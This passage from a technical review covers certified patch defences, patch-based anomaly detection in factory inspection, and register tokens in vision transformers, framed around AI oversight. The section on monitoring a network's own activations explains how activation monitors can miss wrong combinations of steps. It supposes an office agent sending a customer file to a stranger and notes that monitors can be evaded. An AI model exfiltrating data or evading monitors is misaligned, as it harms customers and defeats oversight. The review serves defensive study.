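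By default, though, robust masking doesn't show whether an image was tampered with, because it removes a window for every class from every image. Removing only windows above a threshold would make a removal more informative, but it weakens the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues tested this on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with BagNet-17 and patches covering 2% of the pixels. A threshold that flagged 0.7% of untampered images reduced the share of certified images from 86.7% to 68.0%.

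### What the guarantee costs

Defences of this kind are measured by their clean accuracy, which is their accuracy on untampered images, and their provable or certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which they provably give the right answer under any tampering of the stated size. PatchGuard's results on ImageNette show how both depend on the receptive field. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then provable accuracy.

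| Receptive field | Patch of 1% of pixels | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 96.5% / 88.9% | 96.3% / 86.0% | 96.3% / 82.1% |
| 17 pixels | 95.2% / 89.0% | 95.0% / 86.7% | 94.8% / 83.0% |
| 9 pixels | 92.1% / 85.5% | 91.8% / 82.8% | 91.5% / 79.8% |

Shrinking the receptive field from 33 pixels to 17 lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 points and raises provable accuracy by up to 0.9 points. Shrinking it to 9 pixels lowers both, presumably because such small areas contain too little evidence. Both effects are larger on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with patches covering 6.2% of the pixels. As the receptive field shrank, clean accuracy fell from 87.9% to 83.3% and then 75.0%, while provable accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.8% and then 37.5%.

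Ten classes are easier to tell apart than the thousand in the full ImageNet, where PatchGuard reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% provable accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. The clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 was 76.1%, and that of an undefended BagNet-17 was 56.5%, so the narrow receptive field accounted for nearly all of the lost accuracy and robust masking for about two points. Provable accuracy was only 13.3% without extra training in which the network classified images with its strongest evidence removed.

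The guarantee holds only for a single tampered region of limited size. PatchGuard still certified 50.7% of ImageNette images against a patch 96 pixels wide. A patch 192 pixels wide can affect up to (192 + 17 − 1)/8 = 26 cells per side, the full width of the grid, so the defence does no better than random guessing.

### Masking pixels instead of activations

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal abandoned the narrow receptive field in *PatchCleanser* (2021). They argued that it lowers clean accuracy by limiting the information in each activation, and that certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Their defence instead covers parts of the image and works with any classifier.

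The defence uses a set of masks large enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is. With six masks along each side, a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image requires masks about 64 pixels wide. The classifier labels 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask applied. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and tries every mask in the set as a second mask. If one of these copies keeps its label under every second mask, the defence returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

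The proof requires the classifier to label the untampered image correctly under every pair of masks. Now suppose someone tampers with the image:

- At least one first mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the first round cannot agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong minority label cannot survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.
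- If a wrong label has the majority, the correct label is in the minority. It survives all its second masks, so the defence returns it.

PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, far above PatchGuard on both. Its network can combine information from all positions. The proof works because the tampering is local and the defender can delete parts of the input, so local dependence inside the network is only one way to get this kind of guarantee.

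This takes a lot of computation, since the classifier has to run many times per image. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches to reduce it. It splits a network at some layer and restricts only the layers before the split to small receptive fields. The bound from PatchGuard then gives the number of activations that a patch can have changed, and the defence applies the two rounds of masking to the activations instead of the pixels. The layers before the split therefore run once, and only the unrestricted layers after it have to run repeatedly. The paper's figures below are for ImageNet and a 2% patch, and ViT-B is a standard vision transformer with 12 attention layers.

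| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, undefended | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, ViT-B with all 12 layers local | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, ViT-B with 9 layers local | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet-17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115.1 |

PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in its original paper because Xiang and colleagues left out some extra training data. The all-local transformer is about 90 times as fast as PatchCleanser, but the share of images it certifies is 17 percentage points lower.

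The last row is the most useful for judging how much locality reduces accuracy. The defense in that row has the same 17-pixel receptive field as PatchGuard, but its clean accuracy is about 11 points higher and its certified accuracy 18 points higher. Much of PatchGuard's deficit therefore came from its training and its masking rule. Newer training methods also narrowed the gap between undefended models. BagNet-17 scored 67.3% and ResNet-50 80.1%, a gap of 13 points, compared with the 20 implied by PatchGuard's figures. BagNet-33 trailed ResNet-50 by 7 points.

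For the transformer it was only 4, but that version is local in only one direction, because its attention works within strips 32 pixels wide that run the full length of the image. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most two of the seven strips, which is few enough for a certificate. A heatmap from this model would show little more than which strip the evidence came from. When Xiang and colleagues confined attention to squares of 32 × 32 pixels, accuracy before adding the defence fell to 72.7%, 11 points below the unrestricted model.

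Another way to avoid the loss is to restrict a monitor and leave the main model unchanged. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, did this for object detectors, which draw boxes around things such as pedestrians. An attacker might use a patch to make the detector miss someone. DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector beside a checker built from a robust classifier with small receptive fields, which estimates where the image contains objects of any kind. If the checker finds an object that no box accounts for, the system raises an alert. If the checker misses an object that the detector found, the system keeps the detector's result, so most of the checker's mistakes do no harm. For certified objects, the system provably either detects at least part of the object or raises an alert, and ordinary performance falls by less than 1%. This guarantee is weaker than recovering the right answer,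 but it suits an overseer who can step in after an alert.

### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly built on masking pixels. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figures for ImageNet, with 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that every possible patch is hidden by exactly k of them. If the masked images get different labels, the defence returns a label that appears exactly k times. This is much faster than using two rounds, but the guarantee looks weaker. An attacker may be able to control the labels under all the masks that miss the patch, and could then make a wrong label appear exactly k times too. The theorems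 about how the masks cover the image do not rule this out. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is lower, at 62.1%, but its proof deals with this case.

All of these defences delete part of the image, so the rest must contain enough evidence to classify it. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on traffic signs, where one mask can hide the small central symbol that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs. Under actual attacks, a ResNet-50 was slightly less accurate with the defence (74.6%) than without it (76.6%). Training on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and accuracy under attack to 85.7%, but lowered defended accuracy on clean signs from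 96.1% to 93.7%. Certifying one sign takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each single mask or pair of masks.

Certified accuracy is also measured on untampered test images with known labels, whereas an overseer in practice has an image that someone may already have altered. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that earlier masking defences can never certify such an image if the tampering has changed the classifier's answer. To certify an image, these defences require every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked image, but the copy in which a mask hides the patch gets a different one. MRCert uses additional masks to work out whether the image contains a patch and which label is stable without it. On ImageNet, it achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on tampered images with patches 16 pixels wide, where PatchCURE certified none. The guarantee still assumes that the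 image contains at most one patch of the expected size.

Certifying that a defence will warn of an attack is easier than certifying that it will still give the right answer. In PatchCURE's tests, a defence that raises an alert whenever the classifier's predictions differ across masked copies of an image had a certified accuracy of 74.3% on ImageNet, compared with PatchCleanser's 61.1%. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extended such guarantees to images that the classifier gets wrong or labels inconsistently under different masks. But an attacker can trigger alerts at will, so a warning helps only if someone is available to respond to it.

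## Factory inspection: local defects and wrong combinations

Factories use cameras to look for accidental damage to products, whereas patch defences deal with deliberate changes to images. Factory inspection is the best-measured test of local features for anomaly detection. A manufacturer has many photographs of good products, few of faulty ones, and no complete list of what can go wrong, so the detector usually learns from normal images alone. An overseer of AI systems similarly has many records of ordinary behaviour and few of the failures that matter most.

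### How PatchCore finds a defect

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which compares each patch of a new image with patches from normal images. It uses WideResNet-50, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, without changing its weights.

1. Run the normal images through the classifier and take activations from its middle layers. Average each position's activations with those of its eight neighbours, which gives one vector per position.
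2. Store these vectors in a memory bank. Thin the bank by repeatedly keeping the vector that lies farthest from all those already kept.
3. For a new image, compute the vectors in the same way and measure the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour in the bank.
4. Take the largest distance as the image's anomaly score. Lay all the distances out on the grid, then enlarge and smooth them to get a heatmap.

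Leaving out a small correction for rare stored vectors, the score is

$$s(x)=\max_{p}\;\min_{m\in M}\lVert h_p-m\rVert$$

where h_p is the vector at position p and M is the memory bank. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), an image yields 784 vectors, and a typical product with 200 to 300 training images yields about 200,000. PatchCore uses the maximum where BagNet uses the average, because a scratch may affect only a few of the 784 positions and an average would dilute it.

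Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 images of 15 products and materials. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. PatchCore reached 99.1%, and 99.0% when its bank kept only 1% of the vectors. At the best threshold it misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images, but finding that threshold required the test labels, so a factory should expect somewhat more errors.

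PatchCore's features are less local than the word "patch" suggests. The receptive-field formula gives a width of 91 pixels for the earlier of the two layers PatchCore uses and 267 for the later one, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. The method therefore relies on local content, but its features can also depend on distant pixels. Roth and colleagues found that some context helps, since averaging over 3×3 neighbourhoods worked better than using single positions or larger neighbourhoods.

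### When every patch looks normal

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization for Visual Quality Inspection* (Bergmann, 2022) divides anomalies into structural and logical ones. A structural anomaly, such as a scratch or a dent, adds a local pattern that normal images do not contain. A logical anomaly breaks a rule about the image, such as how many parts there should be or which parts belong together, and can do so without adding a new local pattern.

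In Bergmann's toy example, each normal image is white with one black circle at a random place. A yellow circle is a structural anomaly, and a second black circle is a logical one. To see how PatchCore's rule treats these images, we can reduce each one to five patches and describe each patch by one number, 0 for white and 1 for black. The memory bank then contains only 0 and 1. The number used for yellow is made up.

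| Image | Patches | Largest distance to the bank | Sum of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black circle (normal) | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One yellow circle | 0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two black circles | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No circle | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A better way of scoring individual patches would not help detect a wrong combination of normal patches. Suppose that every patch of a faulty image also occurs in some normal image, and that each patch's score depends on that patch alone. The normal image that contains the faulty image's highest-scoring patch then has a maximum score at least as high, so any threshold that catches the faulty image also flags that normal one.

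The sum in the last column separates all three faulty images from the normal one because it combines the patches differently. But in a real image with 784 positions, a faint scratch barely changes the sum, and ordinary variation between products can easily hide the change. The sum also stays the same when two parts swap places.

Bergmann and colleagues at MVTec built the MVTec LOCO dataset to test detection of both structural anomalies (local defects) and logical anomalies (wrong combinations). MVTec lists 3,644 images in five categories, each with its own rules. A bag of screws must contain two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short one. Each compartment of a pushpin box must contain one pushpin, and the label on a juice bottle must match the juice. The test set has 575 normal images, 432 with structural anomalies and 561 with logical ones.

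Marking the logical anomalies on the images was difficult. If a pushpin is missing, the fault could be anywhere in the empty compartment, so Bergmann marked the whole compartment but gave full credit to a heatmap that highlighted an area the size of one pin. If a bottle of orange juice has a cherry label, either the juice or the label could be the mistake, so Bergmann marked both. *PUAD* (2024) calls anomalies "unpicturable" when nobody can assign them to a specific point. Such anomalies limit attribution as well as detection, because a heatmap cannot show where a fault came from if it has no single location.

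### Adding a global branch

*EfficientAD* (Batzner, Heckler and König, 2023) compares several methods under the same conditions. The student–teacher method in the table is Bergmann's earlier detector, which has strictly limited receptive fields. Its teacher network describes each small patch, and its student networks learn to reproduce those descriptions on normal images. A large error indicates an unfamiliar patch. The other two methods, GCAD and EfficientAD, add a branch that processes the whole image. All figures are AUROC.

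| Method | LOCO, logical | LOCO, structural | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student–teacher | 66.5% | 88.3% | 93.2% |
| PatchCore | 75.8% | 84.8% | 98.7% |
| GCAD | 83.9% | 82.7% | 89.1% |
| EfficientAD-M | 86.8% | 94.7% | 99.1% |

Both patch-based methods do much worse on logical anomalies. PatchCore does better on these than the student–teacher method, perhaps partly because its wider receptive fields can include two parts that don't belong together.

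GCAD keeps a student–teacher pair as its local branch. In its global branch, an encoder compresses the whole image into 32 numbers and then produces a feature for each position. A second network, without this bottleneck, learns to produce the same features. The two agree on normal images. The bottleneck can encode only the kinds of layout that occur in training, so the encoder produces the wrong features when an image contains an extra cable, while the second network can still compute its features region by region. The global branch uses the difference between the two networks' features as its anomaly score.

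GCAD's local branch comes from the student–teacher method, so the table gives a rough before-and-after comparison. Logical detection rose by 17 points, while structural detection fell by about 6 points on LOCO and 4 on MVTec AD. Part of that loss may have occurred because Batzner and colleagues used only one of GCAD's two models in their rerun. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 93.1% for GCAD on MVTec AD, level with the student–teacher method but still well below PatchCore.

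EfficientAD shows that a model can add a global branch without getting worse at detecting structural defects. Its teacher and student have receptive fields of 33×33 pixels. An autoencoder, which compresses the image to 64 numbers and then decodes them, is trained to reproduce the teacher's features. Autoencoders blur fine detail even on normal images, which would cause false alarms, so the student is also trained to predict the autoencoder's blurred output. When an image contains a second cable, the autoencoder's output changes across the image but the student's prediction of it does not, because each part of the prediction depends on one small patch. This difference makes the logical anomaly detectable, and it arises because the student's receptive field is narrow.

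The same restriction appears to improve the heatmaps, because a defect cannot produce unusual features far away. Batzner and colleagues scored heatmaps by how well they covered each marked defect, averaged over three dataset collections. The methods with strictly local descriptors scored highest, with EfficientAD-M at 93.3%, the student–teacher method at 89.7% and GCAD at 88.0%, compared with 80.9% for PatchCore. The student–teacher method beat PatchCore on this measure even though it was worse at identifying defective images. These methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

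EfficientAD still misses small violations of a rule, such as a screw that is two millimetres too long. Batzner and colleagues recommend ordinary measuring techniques for these defects.

### Counting and comparing parts

Another approach keeps the patch features and changes how the detector combines them. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (2023) introduced SINBAD, which describes an image by the distribution of its features, much as a histogram would, and compares that description with those of normal images. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for both detectors on LOCO. SINBAD scores 91.2% on logical anomalies and PatchCore scores 79.7%, while on structural anomalies SINBAD scores 85.5% and PatchCore 87.7%. Much of PatchCore's weakness on logical anomalies therefore comes from taking the maximum patch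 score rather than from the patch features.

Later methods identify the parts explicitly. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes how CSAD divides an image into components without manual labels and compares their histograms with those of normal images. SALAD adds a branch that models the image's composition.

In *LogiCo*, Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026) measured how much performance these methods lose on subtle structural defects. They reran the methods on MVTec AD and two harder collections, VisA and Real-IAD, alongside PatchCore and Dinomaly, a strong patch-based method from 2025. The LOCO column averages the logical and structural results.

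| Method | LOCO | MVTec AD | VisA | Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.6% | 99.1% | 94.9% | 91.7% |
| Dinomaly | 83.4% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| CSAD | 92.9% | 95.8% | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| SALAD | 93.2% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 88.8% |
| LogiCo | 96.3% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 93.8% |

On Real-IAD, CSAD scores 8 points below PatchCore and SALAD scores 3 points below, but SALAD does better than PatchCore on VisA. The gaps are larger for the heatmaps on Real-IAD, where PatchCore scores 92.8% for covering the defects, CSAD 78.9% and SALAD 77.9%.

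LogiCo, Zhang and colleagues' own method, avoids most of this loss by keeping the image's layout in every branch. One branch labels each position with a component, such as "orange", and replaces the features there with that component's average. The training procedure then deletes, swaps or duplicates components, and the branch learns to restore the normal features. A second branch reconstructs fine detail patch by patch, and a third checks the map of labels for wrong quantities. The branches show different strengths when tested separately.

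| Branch | Logical | Structural |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 90.9% | 84.6% |
| Fine detail | 75.3% | 94.9% |
| Quantities | 85.6% | 61.2% |
| All three | 96.5% | 96.0% |

Among the 2026 results on LOCO, LogiCo has the best balance between detecting logical and structural anomalies, and finer component maps raise its two scores to 97.1% and 96.2%. PSAD, which needs some human annotations of parts, detects logical anomalies slightly better, at 97.7% in the same rerun, but reaches only 91.3% on structural ones. Figures from different papers are hard to compare closely. For example, *SALAD* (2025) reports an average of 96.1% on LOCO, almost 3 points more than Zhang and colleagues obtained with the same method.

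A newer benchmark, VID-AD, contains only logical anomalies, in ten scenes photographed under five conditions, including low light and distracting backgrounds. *EviRef* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCore scored 50.3% on it, no better than chance, while the EviRef method scored 92.1%. The method builds separate memories for the area each component covers, for how components are arranged, and for the image as a whole. In one scene it also checks whether a rope's colour matches the colour word on its label.

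Separate memories also help explain an alarm. In images with a single violation, excluding that scene, the memory with the strongest response matched the kind of rule broken in 72.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. However, EviRef assumes a fixed viewpoint, and it flagged a normal tray of cookies because the tray was rotated by about 45 degrees.

### When extra detectors make things worse

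An inspection system can run several kinds of detector and raise an alarm if any of them responds. Li and colleagues tested a version of this in September 2026, combining two PatchCore memories, two detectors that use set features, and one that counts objects matching names such as "screw" and "nut". None of the five needs training on the product.

The five scores have different scales, so Li and colleagues divide each one by a value that 99% of held-out normal images stay below. A calibrated score above 1 is then unusual for that detector. They combine the calibrated scores ŝ_b with

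$$S=\Big(\sum_b \hat{s}_b^{\,6}\Big)^{1/6}$$

The sixth power makes the largest score outweigh the others, so the combined score is close to that maximum. On LOCO, the combination reached 89.0% on logical anomalies and 95.9% on structural ones. Without the counting detector, performance on logical anomalies fell to 85.6%, but performance on structural ones rose to 96.7%.

The drop was far larger on MVTec AD, where nearly all anomalies are structural. The two patch memories alone reached 99.1%, but all five detectors together reached only 78.4%.

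Suppose, for example, that a scratched part scores 1.5 on a patch memory and 1 on counting, for a combined score of about 1.52. If the counting detector miscounts a normal part and scores it 2, while the patch memory scores it 0.9, the combined score is about 2.00, and the normal part ranks as more suspicious than the scratched one. Counting is already unreliable for small, similar parts such as nuts, and it doesn't apply to a piece of leather, which has no parts to count.

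Li and colleagues got 99.1% by switching off the logical detectors, which requires knowing what kind of defect to expect. Zhang and colleagues similarly disabled LogiCo's quantity branch on materials such as wood and leather. *UniSLAD* (2026) notes that MVTec AD's cable, capsule and transistor categories also contain logical anomalies, so describing the dataset as purely structural is only approximately right. Cable was the patch memories' weakest category, at 95.3%, but they scored 100% on transistor.

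Li and colleagues argue that the detectors already supply the necessary evidence and that combining it is the hard part. If an oracle picks the best detector for each image, the AUROC on LOCO comes close to 100%, but picking with hindsight inflates that figure. Five detectors that produced random scores would reach 83% if the oracle took the highest score for each defective image and an arbitrary one for each normal image. Without an oracle, the system classified anomalies as logical or structural with 73.8% accuracy, and only 52.9% for pushpins.

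### Monitoring a network's own activations

PatchCore already monitors a network's activations. The network was trained to classify ordinary photographs and never to recognise a cracked bottle, but a crack changes its activations enough to be detected with a simple measure of their distance from normal ones. An overseer could use the same method on another model by storing its activations during normal operation and flagging positions where later activations are far from all the stored ones. The method's main advantage for detecting kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has observed yet is that it needs no examples of them.

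The recipe works best when normal inputs are all alike, as they are for one product under one camera. Huang and colleagues built EviRef's memories from images with a plain white background, then tested them under the other four conditions. The AUROC of the whole-image features was 60.6%, down from 72.0% when each condition had its own memories. The scores based on the areas and the arrangement of named components lost only 3.4 and 2.4 points, respectively. A language model's normal inputs vary far more than photographs of cookies, so unusual activations may often mean only that a user has raised a new topic.

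False alarms also matter more at that scale. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks images, but a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many alarms to investigate. If 1% of normal inputs trigger an alarm, a service that receives a million normal requests each day will produce 10,000 false alarms a day.

AI systems can also combine normal steps in wrong ways. An office agent might routinely open customer files, compress documents and email people outside the company, and it could send a customer file to a stranger using only these steps. If each activation carried information only about its own step, the argument about the black circles would apply, and a monitor that scored each step and took the maximum could not detect the problem. If later activations also carry information about earlier steps, the combination may produce an unusual activation at a single position. Strict locality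 would therefore make wrong combinations harder for an overseer to detect.

Methods that count or compare parts can also detect wrong combinations, but they depend on knowing what the parts are. Li and colleagues could supply words such as "washer" and state the rules for a bag of screws in one sentence. Nobody has a comparable list for the internal states of a large model. A person trying to evade a monitor can also look for activations that it treats as normal, whereas product defects don't adapt to the inspection system.

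Heatmaps carry over least reliably, because most large models use attention and so lack EfficientAD's strict receptive field.

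## Vision transformers that store image-wide information in background patches

Every patch token in a vision transformer can attend to every other from the first layer onwards, so nothing in the architecture makes a token keep describing its own patch. Most tokens still largely do, but Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that in large models trained for long enough, about 2% of patch tokens, mostly in plain background, lose much of the information about their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. Language models similarly store summaries of a sentence on its commas.

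### What the outlier tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues mainly studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on images without labels. Besides its patch tokens, DINOv2 has a class token, which summarises the image and doesn't correspond to any patch. The researchers measured the norm, or length, of each patch token's final activation vector. In the largest model, most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150.

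These high-norm outliers became distinct around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after the first third of training and only in the three largest of six model sizes. The image patches at those positions closely resembled their neighbours, so the network could discard their contents and lose little information.

To find out what information the outliers held, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens. Some probes predicted local information, such as the token's position in the grid. Others classified the whole image from one randomly chosen token.

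| Probe | Ordinary patch token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Type of aircraft, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A classifier can thus identify an aircraft almost as well from the token for an empty patch of sky as from the class token. Ordinary tokens also carry some information about the image's subject, since they score 65.8% (last row) and one random patch rarely shows enough to pick the right label out of a thousand. The outliers do better than ordinary tokens mainly on fine distinctions, such as telling one aircraft type from another.

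### How they spoil heatmaps

A common heatmap for vision transformers shows how much attention the class token gives each patch in the last layer. In the original DINO model, from 2021, the map outlines the main object fairly cleanly. In DINOv2 and several other models, a few bright spots in the background dominate the map. The map correctly shows where the attention goes, but an auditor could wrongly conclude that the network uses the sky to recognise aircraft, even though the sky token holds information that came from the aircraft.

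Outliers also disrupt software that relies on patch features. LOST, a method for finding objects without labels, starts from a patch that resembles few others, treats it as part of an object, adds similar patches, and draws a box around them. On VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, LOST located an object correctly in 61.9% of images with features from DINO, but in 35.3% with features from DINOv2, which is the stronger model on most tasks.

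### Giving the information a place of its own

Darcet and colleagues suspected that the networks were using spare patches to store and process image-wide information, so they added a few register tokens for the networks to use instead. These tokens correspond to no part of the image, and their starting values are learned in training. The network can use them while it processes an image, and it discards their outputs at the end. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

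They trained three kinds of model with and without registers, including DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions. In all three, the registers removed the high-norm outliers from the patch tokens. Each entry below gives the result without registers, then with them.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Object discovery, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3% / 84.8% | 35.3% / 55.4% |
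| DeiT-III | 84.7% / 84.7% | 11.7% / 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% / 78.1% | 38.8% / 37.1% |

Adding registers made OpenCLIP slightly worse at object discovery, and on a second collection, COCO, its score fell from 31.0% to 27.9%. For this model, Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the value vectors from attention, where the outliers barely showed up even without registers. Registers therefore had little to improve, but this doesn't explain why the score fell.

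Registers still let the network combine information from the whole image, and adding them changed ImageNet accuracy by at most half a percentage point, whereas BagNet, which cannot combine distant evidence, loses accuracy. Registers also moved the image-wide information to a known place. When Darcet and colleagues trained a DINOv2 model with a single register, a probe on that register identified the aircraft type 71.1% of the time, close to the 73.3% that a probe on the outliers reached in the model without it.

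Adding registers did not make the other patch tokens any more local. A probe identified their position 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% of the time with four. An overseer can get a clean map of the patches by leaving the registers out, but that map omits any evidence that reached the answer through them. Some designers deliberately route information through registers, as in *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which uses them to exchange information between the images in a sequence.

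### The neurons behind the outliers

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found a way to avoid this by tracing how the outliers form. In a version of OpenCLIP, they appear after the feed-forward network in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons respond strongly at the outlier positions. The outliers then become attention sinks, tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention.

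Jiang and colleagues could move an outlier to a position of their choice by copying each of these neurons' highest activation there and setting the neuron to zero everywhere else. When they moved outliers to an extra blank token outside the image, that token worked much like a trained register. Object discovery with Meta's released DINOv2 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for the version trained with registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. Switching the neurons off without moving the outliers elsewhere reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the network evidently depends on having these tokens somewhere.

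Another experiment tested what happens to the information in a patch when an outlier is placed there. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it. Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the writing, and the attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the writing with its average colour reduced the rate to 7.6%. The information in those patches therefore seems to disappear rather than move elsewhere. Outliers normally form in patches with little information to lose, but an inspector can't assume that the network has kept a small detail in a plain area.

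They also added a register to the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and stray bright spots disappeared from its attention maps. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model was attending to the wrong man when asked about the one closest to the camera.

Trained registers do not improve every measure of the attention maps. Jiang and colleagues turned DINOv2's maps into outlines of the main object and scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the true outline by the total area the two covered. The version with trained registers scored 33.9%, compared with 38.3% for the version without registers, even though it labelled more individual pixels correctly. The version with a register added without retraining scored 38.9%.

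### How general the finding is

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the probes on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They confirmed the result for the largest DINOv2, where a probe found the position of 45.5% of ordinary tokens but only 7.6% of outliers. They also found outliers in some small models, including versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so model size alone does not explain the outliers.

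Their most useful correction for overseers is that a patch can be bright in an attention map without having a high norm. In the second-largest DINOv2 model they tested, some patches received far too much attention despite having ordinary norms. Deleting high-norm tokens to clean up a heatmap would leave these bright spots in place.

High-norm tokens behave differently in transformers that process images at several scales. In Swin, which limits attention to windows, patches could be reconstructed slightly better from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones. In PVT, which shrinks the grid in stages, a probe recovered the position of high-norm tokens 100% of the time, possibly only because they always occur in the same place. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the cause of high-norm tokens is still unknown.

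A high norm does not always indicate image-wide information either. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports probes on the registers of an image generator. The probes identified the image's class about 90% of the time from some registers and about 2% from others. The registers with the highest norms gave the worst results and held no meaningful information about what the image showed.

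Varma, Rufail and colleagues challenge the original interpretation more directly in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (2026). They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active features, and concluded that outliers mostly hold texture and background while registers hold higher-level concepts. However, they studied the smallest commonly used DINOv2 model, in which neither Darcet nor Baxevanakis found real outliers. They treated the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers, but these were probably ordinary tokens.

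Their test of what the registers do is also hard to interpret. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity of the network's output to the original by 48%, but removing the five least active reduced it by 47%, so the damage had little to do with what the features represented.

### Keeping patches distinct during long training

Registers deal with a small number of tokens that have stopped describing their patches. Meta found a broader problem when it trained DINOv3, a successor with 7 billion parameters, for a million steps. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that in models with more than about 300 million parameters, the quality of patch features declines after early training, while the representation of the whole image keeps improving. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), patch features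 become more similar to the class token as training goes on, and local information is lost. DINOv3 had registers, but they did not prevent this.

Siméoni and colleagues' remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the network with an earlier copy of itself whose patch features were still good. Let the rows of a matrix X be the feature vectors of an image's patches, each scaled to length one. The Gram matrix XXᵀ then contains the similarity of every pair of patches. The added loss is

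$$L_{\text{Gram}}=\left\lVert X_S X_S^{T}-X_A X_A^{T}\right\rVert_F^{2}$$

where S is the network in training, A is the earlier copy, and the double bars with F and the square mean the sum of squared differences over all pairs. Suppose that in the earlier copy two patches of sky have a similarity of 0.90, and a patch of sky and a patch of bird have a similarity of 0.10. If these drift to 0.95 and 0.60, the first pair adds 0.0025 to the loss each time it is counted and the second adds 0.25. The penalty mostly works to keep the bird distinct from the sky.

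DINOv3's patch features substantially outperform DINOv2's, and on tasks about the whole image the model does about as well as models trained on captions. Other developers have adopted the method. *HERO* (2026), a model for tissue images, used a copy from step 200,000 as its anchor and trained for 20,000 more steps with the extra loss.

Gram anchoring preserves the similarities between patches, which is weaker than preserving what each token encodes about its patch. If every patch vector in an image rotates in the same way, the similarities don't change and the loss is zero. The loss would also be zero if each image had a different rotation, but a linear probe trained across many images could then fail.

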